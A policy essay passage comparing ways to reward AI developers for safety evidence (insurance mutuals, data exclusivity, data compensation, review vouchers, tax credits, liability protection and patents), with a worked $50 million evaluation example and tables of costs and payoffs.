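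*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) deals with catastrophic risks and considers copying. Trout argues that companies do too little safety research because they must pay for it in advance while much of the benefit goes to others. Competition for market share also draws money toward making models more capable. And one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company gains only part of the benefit of preventing one.

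Trout also points out that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. A safety measure that halves the chance is worth $250 million to society but only $25 million to the developer. If the measure costs $100 million, the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

Tsoy and Trout explain why companies are likely to spend too little on safety, but neither measured how much companies spend or how much they should. Companies also have reasons to do safety research that these arguments omit or treat only briefly. Many researchers want to work on safety and publish their findings, and a company with a good safety record may attract business customers and face less pressure from governments.

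Trout's remedy is to make the leading developers insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. A mutual would gain from every member's lower losses, so it could pay for a safety method that no single developer would fund and share the method with all of them. It could also refuse to cover a developer that broke its safety rules.

This would reward safety work without withholding the results from other members. But insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage, and Trout acknowledges that the scheme works only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Premiums would be difficult to set, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency or cost. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. A mutual would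 have reason to share safety methods among its members, but less reason to share them with a newcomer that competes with those members.

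## Could exclusivity reward AI safety evidence?

Nobody seems to have proposed data exclusivity for AI safety evidence. Trout lists recent market-based proposals for making AI safer, including private regulators, tax incentives and shared liability, but none would give a developer a right over its test results. Other writers have borrowed different parts of drug regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that regulators should certify frontier models, and that developers would share more safety information to win certification while their proprietary information stayed protected. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* points out that drug companies must submit large amounts of internal documentation, which the FDA reformats for the public.

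To create a right over AI safety evidence, lawmakers would have to adapt the rules for medicines and pesticides. Under exclusive reliance, a developer would publish its evaluation, and for a fixed term the regulator could not use it to approve anyone else's model. Under data compensation, rivals could rely on the evaluation immediately if they paid part of its cost. The regulator could instead give the developer a voucher for faster review of a later model, and the developer could use the voucher or sell it.

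The remaining design rewards safety evidence but leaves rivals free to read and rely on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for published safety research. A bill in the US Senate, the RISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how their models work and fail.

| Design | Who may read | Who may rely | For how long | Who pays |
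|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive reliance | Everyone | Only the originator | A fixed term, then everyone may rely | Followers that have to wait, and their customers |
| Data compensation | Everyone | Anyone who pays a share | Payments end after a fixed term | Followers |
| Faster-review voucher | Everyone | Everyone | One use | Developers further back in the queue |
| Reward that excludes nobody: tax credit | Everyone, after redactions | Everyone | Each year of spending | Taxpayers |
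| Reward that excludes nobody: liability protection | Everyone, after redactions | Everyone | While the disclosures are up to date | People harmed by the model's errors, and the professionals who used it |

### What each design needs

Five conditions decide how well these designs would work. The table also includes patents on safety methods, which developers can already get.

| Design | Approval requirement | Evidence that applies to other models | Fit with short product lives | Verified costs | Bad results |
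|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive reliance | Needed | Needed | Poor | Not needed | Need a separate duty |
| Data compensation | A duty to hold evidence may be enough | Needed | Good | Needed | Need a separate duty |
| Faster-review voucher | Needed | Not needed | Fair | Not needed | Need a separate duty |
| Tax credit | Not needed | Not needed | Good | Needed | Developer must publish, with redactions |
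| Liability protection | Not needed | Not needed | Good | Not needed | Developer must disclose known failures |
| Patent on a safety method | Not needed | Methods often apply | Poor | Not needed | No reward |

Neither the United States nor the EU requires approval for general-purpose models, which rules out exclusive reliance and the voucher for now. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a package of bills that would give the US government mandatory access to frontier models, but mandatory access would not by itself create an approval requirement.

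The EU's Code of Practice already lets a developer skip some duties by pointing to an earlier model, but it requires a level of access that developers lack for most competitors' models. Data compensation could start modestly, with a neutral assessor confidentially comparing the developer's model with a competitor's. The developer could then pay to rely on the competitor's assessment.

Such sharing is useful only if evidence about one model applies to another, and most test scores apply only to the model tested. Evidence is most likely to apply when many companies adapt the same open-weight model, because a test of what the original can do is good evidence about the adapted versions. Evidence that the original refuses dangerous requests is much less useful, because adapting a model can undo the training that made it refuse. Research that validates a test can also apply widely. If an expensive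 trial shows that a cheap test predicts real danger, every developer can use that test.

The right length for an exclusive term depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), one tracker put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a six-month term would cover nearly four releases, and a 24-month term about fifteen. Developers keep selling older models after a new release, so models last longer than 49 days. Even so, the five years that American law gives a new drug would be far too long.

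Data compensation and the tax credit both require someone to check costs. An outside evaluator's invoice is easy to verify, but a developer's internal costs are harder to verify because the same engineers and computers often serve both safety and commercial work. A developer that owns its computers can also choose what price to put on their use. A regulator could count only payments to outsiders, but developers would then have a reason to outsource work that their own staff could do better.

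An exclusivity scheme would need to guard against selective reporting, because AI tests are much cheaper to repeat than drug trials. If an unsafe model passes a test one time in five, a developer that runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass to report. A regulator could require developers to register each evaluation in advance, and could grant exclusivity whatever the result, as the FDA does for paediatric drug studies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also warns that systematic biases shape the evidence the AI community produces. The regulator would have to choose some of the questions itself, or a reward for publishing would produce more evidence with the same biases.

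### A $50 million evaluation

Suppose a law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and four developers have similar models ready. The regulator worries that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. A $50 million trial would show whether a cheap test can measure this risk reliably. If it can, all four developers can use the test to win approval. After 12 months, models will have changed so much that the trial's result no longer applies.

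Each developer earns $3 million a month when all four models are on sale. The originator earns another $1 million a month for each follower that has to wait. For every model on sale, customers receive benefits worth $2 million a month more than they pay. For simplicity, the cheap test costs nothing, all four models pass it, and money next year is worth as much as money today.

If followers can rely on the trial immediately and pay nothing, the originator earns

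12 × $3 million − $50 million = −$14 million.

Each developer therefore waits for another to go first. With a six-month term, the originator earns an additional 6 × 3 × $1 million = $18 million and ends up $4 million ahead. It would break even with a term of about 4.7 months.

| Rule, amounts in $ million | Originator, if it runs the trial | Three followers | Customers | Does the trial happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
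| 0 months | −14 | 108 | 96 | No |
| 6 months | 4 | 54 | 60 | Yes |
| 24 months | 22 | 0 | 24 | Yes |
| 0 months, and each follower pays $12.5 million | 23.5 | 70.5 | 96 | Yes |

The evidence goes out of date before the 24-month term ends, so the followers never get to use it. Each follower would lose money by repeating the trial, which would cost $50 million and bring in at most $36 million. Compared with six months, the longer term gives the originator another $18 million and costs everyone else $90 million. Data compensation does best because all four models go on sale at once.

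In this example, exclusivity turns a loss into a profit only if the trial's result applies for between about eight and 17 months. If the result applied for six months instead of 12, the originator would lose $14 million even if the followers never entered. If it applied for 17 months or more, the originator would recover its $50 million without exclusivity, though it might still delay, hoping someone else would go first. Data compensation can work if the result applies for just over four months or longer.

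Larger sales weaken the case for exclusivity further. A developer earning $30 million a month would recover the cost of the trial in less than two months, and the largest developers earn more. If the law required the trial, such a company would probably pay for it without a reward. If the other figures also rose tenfold, a six-month term would give the company another $180 million for a trial it would have run anyway.

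An approval requirement would therefore be the main reason developers run the tests that approval depends on. Rewards are more useful for research that no regulator demands, such as studying how people misuse a model after release or developing a safety method that also works for competitors' models.

### A tax credit for published research

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit worth 25 percent of a developer's spending on qualifying research. To receive it, the developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

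For the $50 million trial, the credit would be worth $12.5 million, leaving the originator $1.5 million short of breaking even. A 28 percent credit would let it break even. The followers could then rely on the trial from the first day, so followers and customers together would gain $204 million, and taxpayers would pay $14 million.

The proposal is less clear about what the credit is worth. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives $10 million. But it describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, that would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its spending on the research. A true credit would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million.

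The condition that spending must rise also creates odd incentives. In Haykel's example, the 25 percent credit applies to all of the year's spending. A developer that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million would receive $10 million for $1 million of extra research, while one that cut its spending from $60 million to $59 million would receive nothing. Congress could apply the credit only to the increase, but a developer could then gain by cutting its research one year and restoring it the next. A company that makes a loss owes no income tax, so Haykel suggests letting it sell the credit or receive it in cash.

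Qualifying research covers eight broad areas, including data privacy, protection against unauthorised access and collaboration between people and AI. Companies already have good commercial reasons to do some of this work. They could also relabel ordinary product development as safety research, and the tax authorities would find that hard to dispute.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue for a similar credit because developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. They would also reward customers for choosing secure products, and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Taking benefits back could discourage honest reporting, since a developer that published a bad result might have to return its credit.

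A tax credit might be easier to pass than an approval requirement. In 2025 Axios reported that Republicans in Congress had virtually no appetite for new AI regulation and would probably find financial incentives more acceptable.

Prizes would also leave everyone free to use the results. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs. A prize avoids the need to check costs, but somebody has to decide what counts as a breakthrough. A prize for breakthroughs also pays nothing for a careful evaluation that finds no problem, although regulators may need that evidence just as much.

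### Protection from lawsuits

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would reward disclosure without public spending. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing the model's training data, tests, limits and safeguards. It would also have to tell professional users about the model's known failures. In return, nobody could sue the developer for errors the model made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

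The bill is stricter about secrecy than California's law. A developer could redact a trade secret from the model's instructions only if the secret was unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. The developer would have 30 days to update its disclosures after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the model fails. If missing the deadline caused harm, the developer would lose its protection from lawsuits over that harm. Thirty days is a reasonable limit when new models arrive every seven weeks.

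This design gives developers a better reason to report bad results than the others do, because hiding a failure would expose them to lawsuits. However, the duty to update begins only when a developer discovers a failure, so a company might choose not to look hard for one. The bill requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of other companies, which would help if those cards were thorough.

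The value of the protection depends on how many lawsuits a developer expects from professional use, which may have little to do with the value of its evidence. A developer whose main risk is that criminals will use its model to attack computer networks would gain almost nothing by testing for that risk.

People harmed by the errors would also have one fewer company to sue. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office stresses that professionals would remain responsible for their advice (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). But the protection might not make developers much more careless. Tsoy found that, for everyday errors, incentives were similar whether the AI provider or its customers bore the cost of accidents, because customers pay less for a model that causes them problems.

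### Faster review as a prize

A voucher for faster review would cost the government little and would be valuable to a company that wants quick approval. In the example, a developer that got its next model approved two months sooner would earn an extra $6 million, less than the $14 million it needs. But it could sell the voucher to a company earning $100 million a month, which might pay up to $200 million for the same two months. As with paediatric exclusivity, the reward would depend on a successful product's sales, not on the cost or quality of the evidence.

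The FDA is already piloting vouchers for very fast drug reviews. According to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the agency aims to finish these reviews in one or two months instead of six or more, and companies cannot transfer the vouchers. But Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?* objects that a company can earn a voucher by promising to move manufacturing to the United States, then use it for a drug that does not itself merit faster review.

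In Drug Discovery News' *FDA compresses drug review timelines in new national priority initiative*, an industry executive warns that the quick reviews could take staff away from other drugs, including treatments for rare diseases.

For AI, the voucher has a more basic flaw, because it would reward a company for careful testing by giving the regulator less time to check its next model, or a model from another company that bought the voucher. The regulator could avoid this by moving the model to the front of the queue and still giving it a full review, but other developers would then wait longer, including some with safer models.

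### Patents on safety methods

Developers can already patent some safety methods. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Patent Protects AI Models from Data Security “Jailbreak”* describes an application for a system that stops malicious inputs from reaching a language model. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examined OpenAI's 69 patent families (each a group of filings for one invention) and found none on evaluation methods or on the training that makes models behave well.

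OpenAI has filed patent applications for a classifier that flags hateful, sexual or violent text, a tool that removes personal information, and a system that checks an AI agent's planned actions for danger before the agent carries them out. Anthropic itself has filed for only about one patent family, which covers a computer-use agent. Both companies may also have recent applications that the patent office has not yet published.

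PatentVest's explanation is that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps secret what they cannot. This makes sense, since a company would struggle to prove that a rival had copied its training method. Anyone can use the research that OpenAI published without patenting, including its method of training models on people's ratings.

A patent would restrict the use of safety methods more than exclusive reliance would, because a competitor could not use a patented content filter even if it produced its own evidence that the filter worked. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) also describes OpenAI's moderation system, but publishing a method does not give others permission to use it if a patent covers it.

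Patents are also poorly timed for this purpose. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that OpenAI obtained some patents within nine or ten months of filing. That is fast for a patent, but at the 2026 pace five or six new models could come out in that time. The patent could then last for most of 20 years, far longer than a developer needs to recover the cost of a filter.

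OpenAI pledges in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, helps others to do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users". The patent law firm MBHB criticises these exceptions as very broad in *OpenAI's patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024). The last exception arguably covers a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers.

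Anthropic went further with the constitution it uses to train Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released it under a public licence that lets anyone copy it. Neither company seems to count on patents to pay for its safety research.

### Everyone may read, but not everyone may rely

Exclusive reliance lets everyone read the safety evidence immediately, which addresses the main objection to exclusivity, that withholding safety knowledge causes harm. Patents and trade secrets don't have this advantage. Competitors can use a developer's published red-team results to fix their own models without citing them to anyone.

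The reply fails when a safety improvement itself needs approval. Suppose a new training method reduces serious failures from two to one per million conversations. Three followers, each with 100 million conversations a month, want to adopt it. They can read how it works, but for six months the regulator cannot accept the originator's safety evidence in support of their applications. If they keep selling their old models meanwhile, their users will experience 1,800 more serious failures than they would with the new method. An exception for changes that only make a model safer would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the originator's reward.

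Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that companies may have good reason to withhold details that would help people get around their safeguards. The regulator could show such evidence only to developers with strong security. This would keep it from attackers, but also from many independent scientists and new companies. A new company might then be barred from both reading the evidence and relying on it.

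Even full publication may not be enough if a competitor cannot examine the model behind the results to find out why a method worked. Data compensation could help by requiring the originator, in return for payment, to answer reasonable questions or provide supervised access to the model.

### One mistake in four models

Letting developers easily rely on one another's evidence creates the opposite danger, because an error in one evaluation can affect every developer that uses it. Suppose all four models in the example share a dangerous ability, and a $50 million trial has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the cheap test would detect it. If all four developers rely on that trial, the regulator has a 20 percent chance of approving four dangerous models.

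With a second, independent trial, the chance that every trial is wrong would fall to 4 percent, and with four it would fall to 0.16 percent. These figures are optimistic because teams that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, so a different team should run the second trial using a different method. The second trial still brings most of the benefit. If the four developers shared the cost of two trials, each would pay $25 million and still earn $11 million.

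Exclusive reliance would not reliably provide this check. In the example, the followers wait or give up because repeating the trial costs more than they could earn. If sales were ten times higher, they might well repeat it to enter the market sooner, but they would have good reason to copy the approach the regulator had already accepted.

A shared error would also be hard to correct after release. The regulator might have to suspend all four models at once, leaving customers with no approved alternative, and fear of that disruption might make it slow to act. Each follower should therefore have to run some tests of its own, as Eyenuk did for its eye-screening program, even if it pays to use another developer's results for the rest.

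### What competitors may agree on

The four developers in the example could solve the problem by contract, each paying $12.5 million for the trial. This is easier for them than for drug companies because only a few companies make frontier models and they all know each other. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that they are already working together on some safety issues.

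Antitrust law limits such cooperation, though American law treats joint research fairly leniently. Courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and companies that notify the government of a joint project risk paying only actual damages rather than triple damages. Sharing the cost of a trial probably fits within these rules. A promise by all four companies not to release a model until it passes is riskier, because it restricts what they sell. An agreement on prices would be illegal even if higher prices paid for more safety work.

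In July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption to share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The exemption could help one company warn another about an attack on its models, but it would probably not cover an agreement on who pays for an evaluation or when to release a model.

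Mills also reports that critics suspect the leading companies want safety rules partly to keep out smaller rivals. A private testing agreement could do that if the four companies refused to let a fifth use their trial, or charged it $40 million. A data compensation law could give the fifth company a right to join on equal terms. Under a rule like the one for European chemicals, the fifth company would pay $10 million, and the other four would each get $2.5 million back.
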